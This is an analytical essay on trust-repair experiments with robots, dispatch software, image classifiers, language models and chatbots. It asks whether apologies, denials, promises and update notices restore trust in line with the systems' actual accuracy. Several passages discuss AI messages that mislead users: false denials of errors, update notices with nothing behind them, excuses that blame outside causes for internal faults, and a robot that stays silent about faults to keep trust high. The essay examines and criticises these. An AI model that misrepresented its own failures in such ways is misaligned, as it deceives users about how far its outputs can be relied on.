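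Every participant in these groups saw a robot that was right seven times out of ten, so the differences between them can't be a response to its reliability. Believing that the robot can feel regret gives no reason to expect it to pick the right box. Esterwood and Robert report that, among people who rated the robot's capacity for experience highly, apologies and denials stayed effective even after repeated failures. Judged by recovered trust, this is the most successful repair in the series, but it is also the most troubling given the robot's record, because some people kept regaining trust in response to the messages as the evidence against them accumulated.

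The paper says that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see a robot as capable of experience, but warns that this may be deceptive. It also says that if a robot can't do the task any better, an effective repair will lead people to trust it "when they should not". In the news release on the earlier study, Esterwood likewise advised that a robot should master a new task before trying to repair anyone's trust. By that standard, the warehouse robot should not have used apologies to regain full trust, because it had not mastered its task.

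### A promise as a forecast

A promise, unlike an apology, is a claim about the future that the next few attempts can prove false. The kitchen experiment by Karli and colleagues ended before the robot could keep or break its promise.

In the online study reported in *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a robot repeatedly failed by giving verbal and non-verbal information that didn't match, the equivalent of saying "left" while pointing right. It apologised, sometimes adding a warning or a promise. The failures lowered trust overall, and a broken promise lowered it significantly more than a general apology did. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) summarises the same experiment and adds that trust fell further after a broken promise than after no response, and that the first failure lowered trust the most.

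*WSM-Aware HRI* concludes that promises can become "a liability" and that robots should avoid overcommitting. This is sensible advice, but it makes the loss of trust sound like the problem. The robot's behaviour hadn't improved after the promise, and participants could see this when it failed again, so they were right to trust it less.

A larger fall in trust after a broken promise need not be a punishment for breaking it. Suppose a robot had a fault that someone may have fixed. The robot always succeeds if the fault is fixed and succeeds half the time if it isn't. A user who has heard no promise thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault is fixed, and so expects success 75% of the time. Another user hears a promise, becomes 80% sure of the fix and expects success 90% of the time. The robot then fails again, which tells both users that the fault is still there. Both should now expect success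 50% of the time, a fall of 40 percentage points for the user who heard the promise and 25 for the other.

| Expected success rate | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next attempt | 75% | 90% |
| After another failure | 50% | 50% |
| Fall | 25 points | 40 points |

Both users end up with the same accurate estimate. The second user's estimate falls further because the promise had raised it. The harm came before that fall, while the user expected 90% from a robot that would deliver 50%. If people who hear a promise end up with less trust than those who don't, they are also counting the false promise against the robot. This can be reasonable too, since a robot that promises an improvement it can't deliver evidently can't assess its own condition accurately. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need one rating between the promise and the next failure, and another after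 that failure.

The warnings are also worth studying. If experimenters have programmed a robot to fail again, a warning that the problem may return is true, unlike a promise to do better. A warning may produce less trust than a promise would right after the failure, but prevent a larger drop later.

*Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair* (Albayram, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem, judging by its title. A promise is empty if the automation doesn't change afterward, so identifying one requires a record of later performance as well as a trust rating. In their 2022 survey of earlier research, Esterwood and Robert credit work led by Albayram with finding apologies effective, without a comparison with other messages. "Effective" there means that trust rose, whether or not the apologies were empty.

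### Eighty apologies from a taxi program

Ten boxes and three failures give people little to judge by. Quinn (2018) gave them far more in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, a master's thesis at Clemson University. Students played a taxi driver who had up to ten seconds to pick a customer while also watching a simulated radio panel for a call sign, shown as text. A program called TED sorted the customers by distance and estimated the fares. After a practice round without errors, each student completed two blocks of 200 choices. TED failed 40 times in each block, so it was 80% reliable throughout, and each failure cost the student the fare.

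One group read an apology after every failure and the other read a denial. According to the messages, TED failed in one block through lack of competence, for example by not checking a traffic feed. In the other block, it had put another interest first by sending the customer to a different driver, which Quinn calls an integrity failure. After each block, students rated their trust in the automation from 0 to 100.

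| Mean trust out of 100 | Competence failures | Integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| TED apologised | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| TED denied responsibility | 66.8 | 71.2 |

The difference between the two apology ratings was statistically significant, while the difference between the two denial ratings was not. Quinn concludes that apologies repair trust after competence failures and damage it after integrity failures. The experiment can't show either effect, because it had no group without a message and nobody rated their trust before the failures began. A rating of 69.7 could therefore be a recovery, a decline or no change. The experiment does show that students trusted an apologetic program about 8 points less when it admitted to favouring someone else.

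The program was right equally often in all four cases, so a measure based only on error rates would count that difference as a mistake. But a driver who learns from the apology for an integrity failure that TED sends good customers to other drivers on purpose has a reason to be wary, even though the error rate is the same. Trust in a system's intentions therefore needs a different standard from trust in its accuracy.

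The ratings do not suggest that trust exceeded reliability. All four are below 80, although a trust rating is only loosely comparable to a success rate. Students also rated how much they had relied on TED, averaging between 73 and 77 whichever way Quinn grouped them. The type of message made no significant difference. Self-reports are a poor substitute for observed reliance, but the task offered little else to measure. Failures came at random after the student had selected a fare, so students apparently could not spot a bad recommendation and reject it.

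According to Quinn, an apology works partly by suggesting that the failure is unlikely to happen again. Each student in the apology group read 80 apologies over two blocks, and within each block another failure followed 39 of the 40. The program had only five texts for each kind of failure, so students would have read each text about eight times if it used them equally often. Quinn recognises that repeated apologies could come to seem meaningless, and suspects that they would with less reliable systems. That may have happened here by the twentieth apology, or even the third, but a single rating at the end of each block can't show whether it did.

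The thesis ends with the hope that systems could vary their messages according to their reliability, so that trust would rise and fall with performance. Testing that would require a program whose reliability changed, but Quinn's program stayed at 80%.

### Puzzles with a robot that fails every second time

The 2026 study by Tabatabaei and colleagues has more ratings and a physical robot. At the University of Melbourne, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, which placed four of the seven pieces in each. The first puzzle went perfectly, but the robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where another shape belonged, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it had the piece. The failure was the same each time for 18 people and different each time for the other 36.

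Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust fell from 6.66 after the first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. After that it changed little. After the second failure, it rose somewhat among people who saw the same fault repeated and fell slightly among the others. It fell slightly in both groups after the third. None of these differences was statistically significant.

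The robot's record was the same at every rating after the first, so there was no reason for trust to keep falling. Each time, it had failed in half the puzzles (one of two, two of four and three of six) and had placed 87.5% of the pieces without trouble (seven of eight, 14 of 16 and 21 of 24). By the end, people had seen three times as many failures as they had after the second puzzle, but also three times as many successes. An experimenter who counted only the failures might have expected trust to erode and credited the robot's apologies with preventing it.

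The first rating fits the robot's record least. Tabatabaei and colleagues included a faultless puzzle so that people could form an accurate picture of the robot's abilities, but a single faultless puzzle makes a robot that will fail in half of them look more reliable than it is. Participants' first rating was 6.66, nearly the highest possible, even though the experimenters had told them to expect occasional minor errors. Much of the drop after the first failure was probably a correction, but a recovery score would treat 6.66 as the level to restore.

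The study also varied how the robot reacted to its three failures, and every participant saw all three reactions, in varying order. After one failure, the robot said nothing. After another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to make any fixes. After the third, it named its mistake, apologised and fixed the problem if a piece was out of place or still on the table.

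For misplaced pieces and failed grasps, both kinds of acknowledgement produced clearly higher trust than silence. Participants didn't trust the robot that fixed its error significantly more than the one that left the work to them. Estimated trust was higher for the robot that fixed its error, and with 54 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, a vague apology appears to have produced most of the gain in trust that an actual repair did, even though the questionnaire asked about reliability and skill. This is the result in the experiment that comes closest to showing trust exceeding performance.

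Some of the increase may have been justified. A misplaced triangle made one participant suspect their own reading of the puzzle, and others didn't know whether to step in. When the robot acknowledged a mistake, they knew it was the robot's and had a reason to look for it. But the robot stayed silent after one failure in three. A participant who concluded from the first two acknowledgements that the robot reports its errors, and then took silence to mean that all was well, would have missed the third failure. An acknowledgement is evidence about the error it reports, but whether it is also evidence about the next one depends on how often the robot catches its mistakes, which participants could learn only by watching several.

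Acknowledging a freeze, by contrast, brought no significant benefit. Tabatabaei and colleagues think it may even have lowered trust, because people who would have taken a short pause for normal processing were told it was a fault. They suggest that in some contexts a robot may not need to mention a failure. That is reasonable if the pause is harmless. But if the pause is an early sign of a fault that will matter later, the purpose of the message is to lower trust, and a robot designed to keep trust ratings high would omit it.

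After the second failure, people who had seen two different faults rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same one twice, though both groups had seen the same number of failures. The gap had gone by the third failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that varied faults make the problem seem widespread, while a repeated one seems confined to a single part. That inference is sound, and it has practical value because each type of fault always happened on the same piece, with freezing on the robot's second, misplacement on its third and the failed grasp on its fourth. By the final puzzle, an observant participant in the repeated-fault group could have predicted exactly when to watch the robot. They might then have justifiably trusted it less on that piece and more on the other three, but a single rating of the whole robot wouldn't show the difference.

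### When more failures should change trust

The appropriate level of trust in a system can change even when its error rate doesn't. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions, although it kept making errors at the same rate. In another study, by Kahr and colleagues, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system more as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. Their increased trust seems justified, because a system is more useful when its errors are predictable, even if it makes just as many. People in the robot study may have learned the same skill or simply grown used to the robot. Trust ratings would be similar in both cases, so researchers would need to count the errors people caught in each session to distinguish them.

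After one failure and one apology, a high trust rating could come from someone who has rightly judged the failure to be a fluke or from someone who believes whatever the robot says. The main advantage of letting a system fail more than once is that ratings before and after each failure can separate the two. The first person's trust should settle near the robot's record, with each new failure changing it less, while the second person's should recover after every message. On the whole, participants in these experiments behaved more like the first person, except those who thought the warehouse robot could feel.

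However, an experiment in which the robot keeps failing can't distinguish people who judge it carefully from people who have given up on it. Both will refuse to trust it again after the third wrong box, and both will be right. They would differ only if the robot improved. After a long enough run of right boxes, people who followed its record would start to trust it again, while those who had given up would not, and the loss that Esterwood fears would then be real. The systems in the warehouse, taxi and puzzle experiments never improved, so the three-strikes rule has not been tested in a case where it would be a mistake.

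## Same accuracy, different trust: the image-classification experiment of 2024

Experimenters can test whether people give up on a system too soon only if the system recovers after failing. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) used such a system in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They recruited 300 people online to classify pictures with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time on the first ten pictures, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten. Before the last ten, each participant read an apology, a denial, a promise or a notice that the AI's model had changed, or got no message. The AI was equally accurate in all five groups.

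Half the participants classified shapes and half classified animals, with 30 people per message in each task. Half the pictures showed something familiar, such as a circle or a horse. The rest showed something participants were unlikely to recognise, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or a "Scleratice", a shape the researchers made up. The shapes task follows *You Complete Me*, an earlier study of how people rely on an AI whose expertise overlaps with theirs or complements it, but Pareek and colleagues left out that study's feedback on performance. Participants could still see for themselves when the AI called a rectangle a circle, but they never learned whether it was right about a Scleratice.

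The AI's label appeared three seconds after each picture. Participants marked the label as accurate or inaccurate and said how confident they were. After every ten pictures, they filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. They judged the AI's labels correctly for 99.7% of the familiar shapes and 90.4% of the familiar animals. For unfamiliar shapes and animals, the figures were 49.8% and 49.2%, about chance.

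An AI that is right 80% of the time makes two mistakes in ten, but the paper says that the AI made its "sole mistake" on the seventh picture in both the first and the last phase, which would make it 90% accurate. Perhaps the phrase refers only to familiar pictures. One mistake among five familiar pictures and another among five unfamiliar ones would give 80% for each kind. A participant's comment that the AI got "something as easy as a cow" wrong after apologising fits this reading. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between messages, because every group saw the same schedule, but it does affect a comparison of trust with accuracy. A user who estimated 85% would be five points too high if the AI was 80% accurate and five points too low if it was 90% accurate.

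### Trust before and after the messages

Trust fell when the AI's accuracy did, by similar amounts in the two tasks.

| Mean trust (1 to 7) | After the first phase (80% right) | After the second phase (20% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 3.94 | 3.20 |
| Animals | 4.42 | 3.72 |

These averages show that a trust rating reveals little about an AI's accuracy. People in the animal task gave an average trust rating of 3.72 to an AI that had just been wrong eight times out of ten. The average was only slightly higher, at 3.94, in the shapes task, where the AI had just been right eight times out of ten.

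All four messages began with a remark that the participant seemed to mistrust the AI's recent assessments, and ended with a hope for renewed trust. In between, the apology said sorry for any mistakes, the denial claimed that the AI had identified the pictures correctly, and the promise was to do better. The update notice said that the AI's performance was closely tied to its machine learning model, which "has just been updated".

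Pareek and colleagues compared the groups' trust after the last phase, adjusting for earlier trust and for people's general attitude to automation. The differences from the group that received no message can be derived from the contrasts they report.

| Difference in final trust from no message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
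| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |

Only the update notice clearly did better than no message. The apology's one significant advantage was over the denial, although Pareek and colleagues describe it as effective too. In each task, the apology's lead over no message was less than twice the standard error. But the results of the two tasks agree closely, which makes a small benefit more believable than it would be from either task alone.

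The update group ended with more trust than participants had reported after the first phase, so its recovery score would be over 100%. The researchers tested the messages against each other and not against that starting level, so the evidence that the update led to more trust than the other messages is stronger than the evidence that trust rose above its starting level. The update group was also the only one that waited six seconds before the last phase, a pause meant to make the update seem real.

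### Which group judged the AI correctly

Final trust differed between the denial and update-notice groups by 0.95 points for shapes and 1.06 for animals. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% had changed trust by only about 0.7 points. The AI performed identically for both groups, so its accuracy can't explain the difference between them. If trust is supposed to match accuracy, at least one group must have trusted the AI too much or too little.

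The ratings alone can't identify that group. The update may have persuaded people to trust the AI too much, or people who read no message may have trusted it too little. Both could also be true, or everyone could have trusted it too much, by different amounts. *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, a later workshop paper (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026), lists how to quantify miscalibration among its open questions.

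Trust after the first and last phases can be compared without converting it into percentages, because the AI was equally accurate in both and the same people rated it on the same questionnaire. In the group that received no message, trust recovered only partly. In the group that received the denial, it stayed close to where it had been when the AI was wrong four times out of five. If the ratings after the first phase were about right for this AI, then both groups ended up trusting it too little, while the update notice restored trust to about the right level, or perhaps slightly above it.

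This is some of the best evidence that a repair message can help users by raising their trust. In the experiments where the system kept failing at the same rate, lower trust was usually a fair response. Here the AI's accuracy had recovered, but many people who read no message were slow to trust it again. One of them recalled that the AI had got all the familiar shapes right in the first phase but had made mistakes on them in the next two. The first and last phases followed the same schedule of errors, so this person seems to have forgotten or never noticed a mistake in the first phase, then held the same kind of mistake against the AI in the last.

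But people who read no message may have had a sensible reason for caution. The AI's accuracy had dropped once without explanation, and they couldn't know that it wouldn't drop again. The AI was right on 80% of the last ten pictures and 60% of all thirty. Using one figure rather than the other can reverse the conclusion about the update notice, as an example with invented estimates shows.

| | Estimated accuracy | Error against the last phase (80%) | Error against the whole record (60%) |
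|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 55% | −25 points | −5 points |
| Model update | 75% | −5 points | +15 points |

The last phase is the better standard only if the AI has changed for good. If the AI got four of the last five familiar pictures right, that result is 64 times as likely from an AI that is right 80% of the time as from one that is still right only 20% of the time. Participants therefore had good reason to believe that the slump had ended, but not that it wouldn't return.

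An update notice gives users a reason to disregard the bad phase, because a different model produced those labels. If the notice is true and the new model is better, users who respond to it are reasoning well. A promise to do better gives them much less to go on. One participant thought that the AI saying it would improve didn't mean it would, and another assumed that it had already been doing its best.

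The notice announced a new model without saying it was better, yet participants assumed it was. "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements," one wrote. The AI was simulated and had no model to update, but the assumption was correct in this case because the researchers had scheduled the improvement.

Reactions to the denial suggest that people were judging more than accuracy. The denial was plainly false to anyone who had watched the AI mislabel a rectangle, and some participants called the AI deceptive. Their trust afterwards was probably too low for the AI's accuracy, but they were right to doubt what it said about itself. By contrast, one person in the update group reported feeling less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose. A single trust score combines judgements of accuracy and honesty, so part of the gap between the denial and the update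 may reflect a difference in perceived honesty.

Trust in an equally accurate AI also differed for reasons other than the messages. People whose trust was one point higher after the first phase tended to end about half a point higher, even after controlling for their trust in the second phase and the message they read. Some of that difference may arise because some people habitually choose higher numbers on a seven-point scale.

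### Judging the unfamiliar by the familiar

Participants could not directly check the labels on unfamiliar pictures, so many of them used the familiar ones as a guide. If the AI had just recognised a horse, they were more likely to accept its label for a markhor. Pareek and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of accepting a label after the AI got the preceding familiar picture right, divided by the odds after it got that picture wrong. They report ratios of 1.62 for shapes and 1.56 for animals. But the coefficients they print imply 1.60 and 1.78, so the effect for animals was probably larger than the published ratio suggests. With a ratio of 1.6, someone who accepts half the labels after a familiar mistake would accept about 62% after a familiar success.

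The paper calls this trust calibration, but it is closer to what Lee and See call resolution. People accepted more labels when the accuracy they could see was higher, but that doesn't show that they accepted the right number.

The AI's performance on familiar pictures was a good guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, if it was equally accurate on both kinds and its errors fell at random within each phase. Under those assumptions, its label for an unfamiliar picture was right 73% of the time after a familiar success and 40% of the time after a familiar mistake. That is an odds ratio of about 4, so participants' acceptance shifted in the right direction but by less than the evidence justified.

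| How to judge labels for unfamiliar pictures | Judgements that are right |
|---|---|
| As participants did | 49–50% |
| Accept every label | 60% |
| Accept a label only if the AI got the preceding familiar picture right | 68% |
| Accept every label in the 80% phases and reject every label in the 20% phase | 80% |

Participants did no better than someone who accepted half the labels at random. The AI was right 60% of the time over the whole session, so unless participants were more inclined to accept wrong labels than right ones, they must have accepted about half or fewer. This points to under-reliance in what people did as well as in how they rated the AI. However, the figures combine all three phases and all five groups, so they don't show whether the under-reliance began after the slump or was there from the start. Participants also received a fixed payment, which gave them little reason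 to work out a strategy.

The guide misleads when an AI's accuracy differs between the cases people can check and the cases they can't. Suppose an AI is right about 80% of common animals but only 40% of rare ones, perhaps because it learned from few pictures of rare species. A user who accepts its label for a rare animal only when it has just recognised a common one will judge 44% of the rare-animal labels correctly. Rejecting all of those labels would give 60%. The opposite error is possible if an AI is inaccurate on everyday cases but excellent on the specialised ones people need it for. Pareek and colleagues recognise both dangers and suggest letting users work with an AI on familiar tasks where its accuracy is representative of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

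Fixing only the visible errors may therefore be enough to restore trust. If the AI had returned to 80% accuracy on familiar pictures but stayed at 20% on unfamiliar ones, participants would have had almost no way to notice. Their trust might well have recovered just as far, and they would have extended it to the labels they most needed help with.

### The missing counts of right and wrong labels accepted

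The experiment recorded whether participants accepted each label, with 4,500 records per task. This kind of data is needed to tell whether people became better at judging the labels or just more willing to follow them. But Pareek and colleagues don't report acceptance for each message, either overall or split by whether the label was right, and the paper gives no link to the data. The update notice may have led people to accept more right labels in the last phase, more wrong ones, or both. Or it may have raised their ratings without changing what they did.

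Any effect on decisions would have to show up in the unfamiliar pictures. In the shapes task, participants made only six errors in 2,250 judgements of familiar shapes, two in each phase, so their trust in the AI can hardly have mattered there. They had no knowledge of the unfamiliar pictures, and they couldn't recognize a wrong label from the name, because the AI's wrong labels were other names of the same kind, such as "Pyrangle" for a Scleratice. A message could make people more willing to accept the AI's labels for these pictures, which would help at 80% accuracy and do harm at 20%, but it didn't help them tell which labels were wrong.

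Even the full data would answer the question only roughly. Each message group judged 150 unfamiliar pictures per task in the last phase. If the AI was right about 80% of them, 30 of those judgements concerned a wrong label, or 60 across the two tasks. With so few, chance alone could make two messages differ by up to about 18 percentage points in how often people accepted wrong labels.

### An update that improves nothing

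In all five groups, the AI's accuracy returned to 80% straight after the message. No group saw an update notice followed by accuracy that stayed at 20%, so the experiment cannot show whether the notice is safe.

People could respond to such a notice in at least two ways. They might reassess the AI and lower their trust if the errors continued, or they might trust it more because of the notice itself, regardless of how it performed afterward. Some participants' comments fit the first response, including one from a person who wanted to trust the updated AI and added that it also seemed to do better. Both responses would produce the same high ratings when accuracy improves, so telling them apart would require an AI that stays inaccurate after the notice. Participants also didn't rate their trust between reading the message and starting the last phase, so we can't tell from this experiment how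 much of the gain came before they saw any new labels.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) gives reason to take the worse possibility seriously. It reports that describing a system as AI can lead people to believe in its performance even when it has no working function. People may also notice changes without being told about them. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) points to Reddit discussions in which users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, talked about perceived changes in its suggestions. But noticing a change is easier than judging whether it is an improvement, particularly on tasks that users can't check.

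In the nearest test, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), updates could make a system worse. Participants watched a program move around a grid, where it earned points for collecting some coloured balls and lost points for collecting others or touching lava. They corrected its moves, and the system then offered a replacement program that agreed better with their corrections. The researchers warned them that an update could help or harm. In a group where every update took effect automatically, only 65% of updates improved the program's average score across 18 boards.

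Other participants watched the old and new versions play side by side before choosing between them. When the update was harmful, people who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version 42.0% of the time, while those who watched a board selected to show the biggest difference in score did so 72.7% of the time. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people often assume an update is an improvement. This may only partly explain the 42.0% result, because some updates probably helped on the board people had corrected but did harm on others, which would have made the demonstration misleading.

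At the end, participants could let their program play a round for a bonus or play it themselves. Among people who had seen the revealing boards, those who let the program play had better programs than those who didn't. The other groups showed no such difference. This is evidence that trust followed quality, which the researchers could detect because the quality of participants' programs varied. Satisfaction ratings would not have shown this, since they were about equal for the two kinds of demonstration, at 4.98 out of 7 for the board participants had corrected and 4.90 for the revealing one.

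The programs' accuracy had not dropped just before the updates in this study, and participants had supplied the corrections behind each update, which may have made them more likely to expect an improvement. The group that received only a text notice also could not decline the new version. It is still unknown how many people would accept a harmful update based on a notice alone.

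## Apologies from AI advisers and chatbots

Participants in the image-classification experiment could only accept or reject each label. When an AI gives its advice as a number, researchers can also detect a partial loss of trust, because people may adjust their own estimates only part of the way towards the AI's. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of a 2026 research paper with the same title, describes two studies that measured reliance this way after an AI or a human expert made a mistake.

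In one task, participants estimated weights, which have a right answer, and in the other they scored attractiveness, which is a matter of taste. They saw the adviser give accurate estimates and then make a large error. The adviser then did nothing, simply apologized, or apologized and gave a cause. The researchers measured people's confidence in the advice and how much they used it (from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully) before and after.

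Weight of advice fell by an average of 0.45 when the AI erred and apologised, and by 0.34 when the human expert did. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, giving a cause for the error helped, and blaming an outside cause restored more reliance than blaming the AI itself. Blaming an outside cause also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. In the attractiveness task, giving a cause did not improve reliance.

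OwnYourAI reports an F-statistic of 55.27 for the advantage of apologies that cite outside causes, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the company doesn't say how many people took part or what share of the lost reliance was recovered, so the size of the repair is unclear.

### Whether people should have returned to the advice

A fall of 0.45 after one mistake could be close to right. Suppose a person's weight estimates have a standard error of 10 kg and the AI's have one of 5 kg. The best weight to give the AI's advice is then 0.8, as it was for the brick-counting robot. If one in ten of the AI's estimates is wrong by 30 kg, its standard error over all ten rises to about 10.6 kg, and the best weight drops by 0.33 to 0.47. That drop is almost the same as people's reaction to the human expert and somewhat less than their reaction to the AI.

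If the 30 kg error never happens again, the best weight is still 0.8, and any lasting drop below it is a mistake. The right response depends on how accurate the adviser is after the apology. OwnYourAI doesn't report this accuracy or compare it with people's reliance, so the results don't establish that the apology citing an outside cause brought people back to a sensible level of reliance.

An average weight can also hide good judgement. If one in ten of an AI's estimates is absurd, a person who recognises and ignores those and gives the rest a weight of 0.8 has an average weight of 0.72. Someone who gives every estimate a weight of 0.72 has the same average but moves most of the way towards the absurd ones. To tell these people apart, researchers would need to report the weights given to good and bad advice separately.

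The difference between the AI and the human expert is harder to justify by accuracy if both gave the same estimates. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a similar difference in an earlier University of Wisconsin experiment, in which 160 students forecast hospital room scheduling with advice from either a computer system or a human specialist. The students reported equal trust in the two at the start. After faulty advice halfway through the 14 trials, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to below 45%, while use of the specialist's fell by about 5%.

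Researchers call this pattern algorithm aversion. People may have some reason for it, since a specialist who notices a mistake will probably take more care next time, while a program may repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions arise. But Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys experiments in economics and concludes that people underuse some helpful systems and over-rely on some deficient ones. An apology that raises reliance on every system would reduce the underuse but worsen the over-reliance.

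### An excuse that works whether or not it is true

The two causes given in the apology studies were very similar. When the AI blamed itself, it said that the tool did not yet support certain features in the image. When it blamed something else, it said that the information fed into it had not included similar images. Either way, users should expect more errors on images of that kind and have no particular reason to doubt the advice on others. If anything, the first message is more encouraging, because "not yet" implies that someone is working on the problem.

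People still relied on the AI more after the second message. The researchers suggest that users think of an AI's competence as fixed, so an admitted limitation seems permanent while an outside cause does not. But missing training data also limits the AI, and nothing in the message indicated that anyone had added the data. People seem to have relied on the AI more because of where the blame was placed, not because they could better predict the AI's accuracy.

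The researchers recommend that AI advisers that don't imitate people blame outside causes when they apologise on tasks with right answers. Their ethical concerns include whether an AI should apologise at all and whether its apologies draw blame away from the developers. They call an apology "deceitful" if it blames an outside cause for an internal fault, but suggest that this might be acceptable where kindness matters more than strict honesty, such as when keeping people calm while they use a navigation aid in a high-stakes situation.

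That example better supports warning users than reassuring them. If the navigation aid is faulty, its users need to know so that they can check their position some other way. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned, needed such a warning.

Deceit would also make honest excuses less useful. Suppose a developer programs an adviser to blame its data after every error because this restores the most reliance. The message then appears whether the data or the program was at fault, so it doesn't help users tell which. Users who realise this should ignore the message, but others will rely on the adviser more even when it is about to fail again.

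It is also not settled that shifting the blame works. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants considered AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* tested accepting blame and blaming others with 193 people who made investments with an AI's advice, and found that the effect of the apology depended on whether the agent seemed human or machine-like. Chen, Luo and Yin's *Trust repair after failures in online health consultation services* studied 512 people's reactions to generative AI doctors and found that the effect of blame depended on whether the AI offered information or emotional support.

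A developer who followed these results would have one product accept the blame and another deflect it after the same fault. A true account of the cause would be the same for both products, and users could act on it.

### One wrong answer in twenty

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) reports an experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which the system's accuracy after the failure is known. The researchers showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 general trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Each person received one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of the model's capabilities, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. After each answer, they rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

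Trust dropped immediately after the error, then rose quickly at first and more slowly later. Which of the three aids people received made no difference to the recovery. Since everyone received one, the 17 right answers that followed may have restored trust without any help from the aids.

Careful judgement would produce a recovery of this shape. The rule of succession, used earlier for the evacuation and warehouse robots, gives an estimated chance that the next answer is right of 75% before the error and 60% just after it. Three right answers bring the estimate back to 75%, and the remaining 14 raise it to 91%, so about half the rise comes in the first three questions after the error. An observer who started with no opinion of the model should finish with more trust in it than before the mistake.

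Trust in the model recovered far more slowly than the ratings of individual answers. This may be reasonable, since a right answer to question 4 deserves a high rating whatever happened on question 3, while an opinion of the model should take both into account. But participants also expressed distrust that persisted despite the model's later accuracy, and some of them probably trusted it too little by the end, when the evidence was strongly in its favour.

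The effect of a repair message on users' decisions would depend on how well they would do without the model. Suppose a user knows the answers to 60% of trivia questions and can't tell which of the model's answers are right. After the model makes an error, the user adopts half of its answers and answers the other questions alone. A repair message then persuades the user to adopt 90% of the model's answers.

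| Expected right answers out of 20 | Model right on 19 of 20 | Model right on 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| User adopts half the model's answers | 15.5 | 11.0 |
| User adopts 90% of them | 18.3 | 10.2 |
| Effect of the message | +2.8 | −0.8 |

Renewed reliance on the 95% model is reasonable because it brings the user almost three more right answers, and following the model on every question would raise the total slightly further. With the 50% model, the same message and change in behaviour leave the user worse off. The message helps only if the model is right more often than the user, which here means more than 60% of the time.

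Users can't tell the two models apart right after the error. Two right answers followed by a wrong one are about 2.8 times as likely from the 50% model as from the 95% model, so someone who first thought the two equally likely should now favour the worse one. After two more right answers the evidence is roughly even, and after five it favours the better model by about nine to one. Users therefore have the least reason to believe a repair message when it comes straight after the error. A few questions later they hardly need it, provided they can recognise right answers.

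Martell and colleagues advise developers to put accuracy first, and suggest that repair strategies may help most when a model is reasonably skilled. Most advice on AI apologies omits that condition. Their warning that early errors may "irrevocably" damage users' calibration is harder to support. Trust was still rising, and 20 questions are too few to show permanent damage. No participant saw the error late in the experiment, so it can't show that early errors are worse.

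The design also makes any increase in trust look wise, because every answer after the third was right. A participant who believed every answer would have done as well as one who checked. Confidence scores could in principle help people tell right answers from wrong ones, if the scores were low when the model was wrong. Testing that would require several wrong answers after the scores appeared. The 95% figure also applies only to these trivia questions, because a language model's accuracy varies widely from task to task.

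### Chatbots that apologise and chatbots that explain

A shopping chatbot usually has to solve one problem, and the customer soon finds out whether it has. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people deal with a chatbot in a simulated customer service conversation. The chatbot either misunderstood the request or failed to understand it at all, then attempted one of four repairs or none.

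Two of the repairs, an apology and a question asking for the customer's help, came from human behaviour. The other two, a local explanation showing what influenced the particular response and an offer of alternative options, came from research on explainable AI. The apology, the explanation and the options all raised trust compared with no repair, while the question didn't. Overall, the human-like and system-like repairs did not differ significantly.

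Konopka and Wiesche ran a further experiment with 261 people. According to TU Dortmund's account of the research, *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, the two types of repair restored trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after a system-like repair. Trust ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

The university's illustration of the repairs suggests one reason. The local explanation displays numbers beside words, such as +0.78 for "Jeans" and −0.13 for "Cap", apparently to show how much each word influenced the chatbot. A customer asking about a missing cap could see that the chatbot had given too much weight to "Jeans" and rephrase the request. The apology, "I apologize for my mistake. You're right," doesn't tell the customer what went wrong. It also isn't evidence that the chatbot was wrong if the chatbot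 would say the same thing to a customer who was mistaken.

But people may have continued simply because it was easy. The illustration shows the alternative options as three buttons, and pressing a button takes less effort than writing another message or looking for help elsewhere. Continued use is good for the shop if it reduces calls to staff, but it is good for the customer only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of working.

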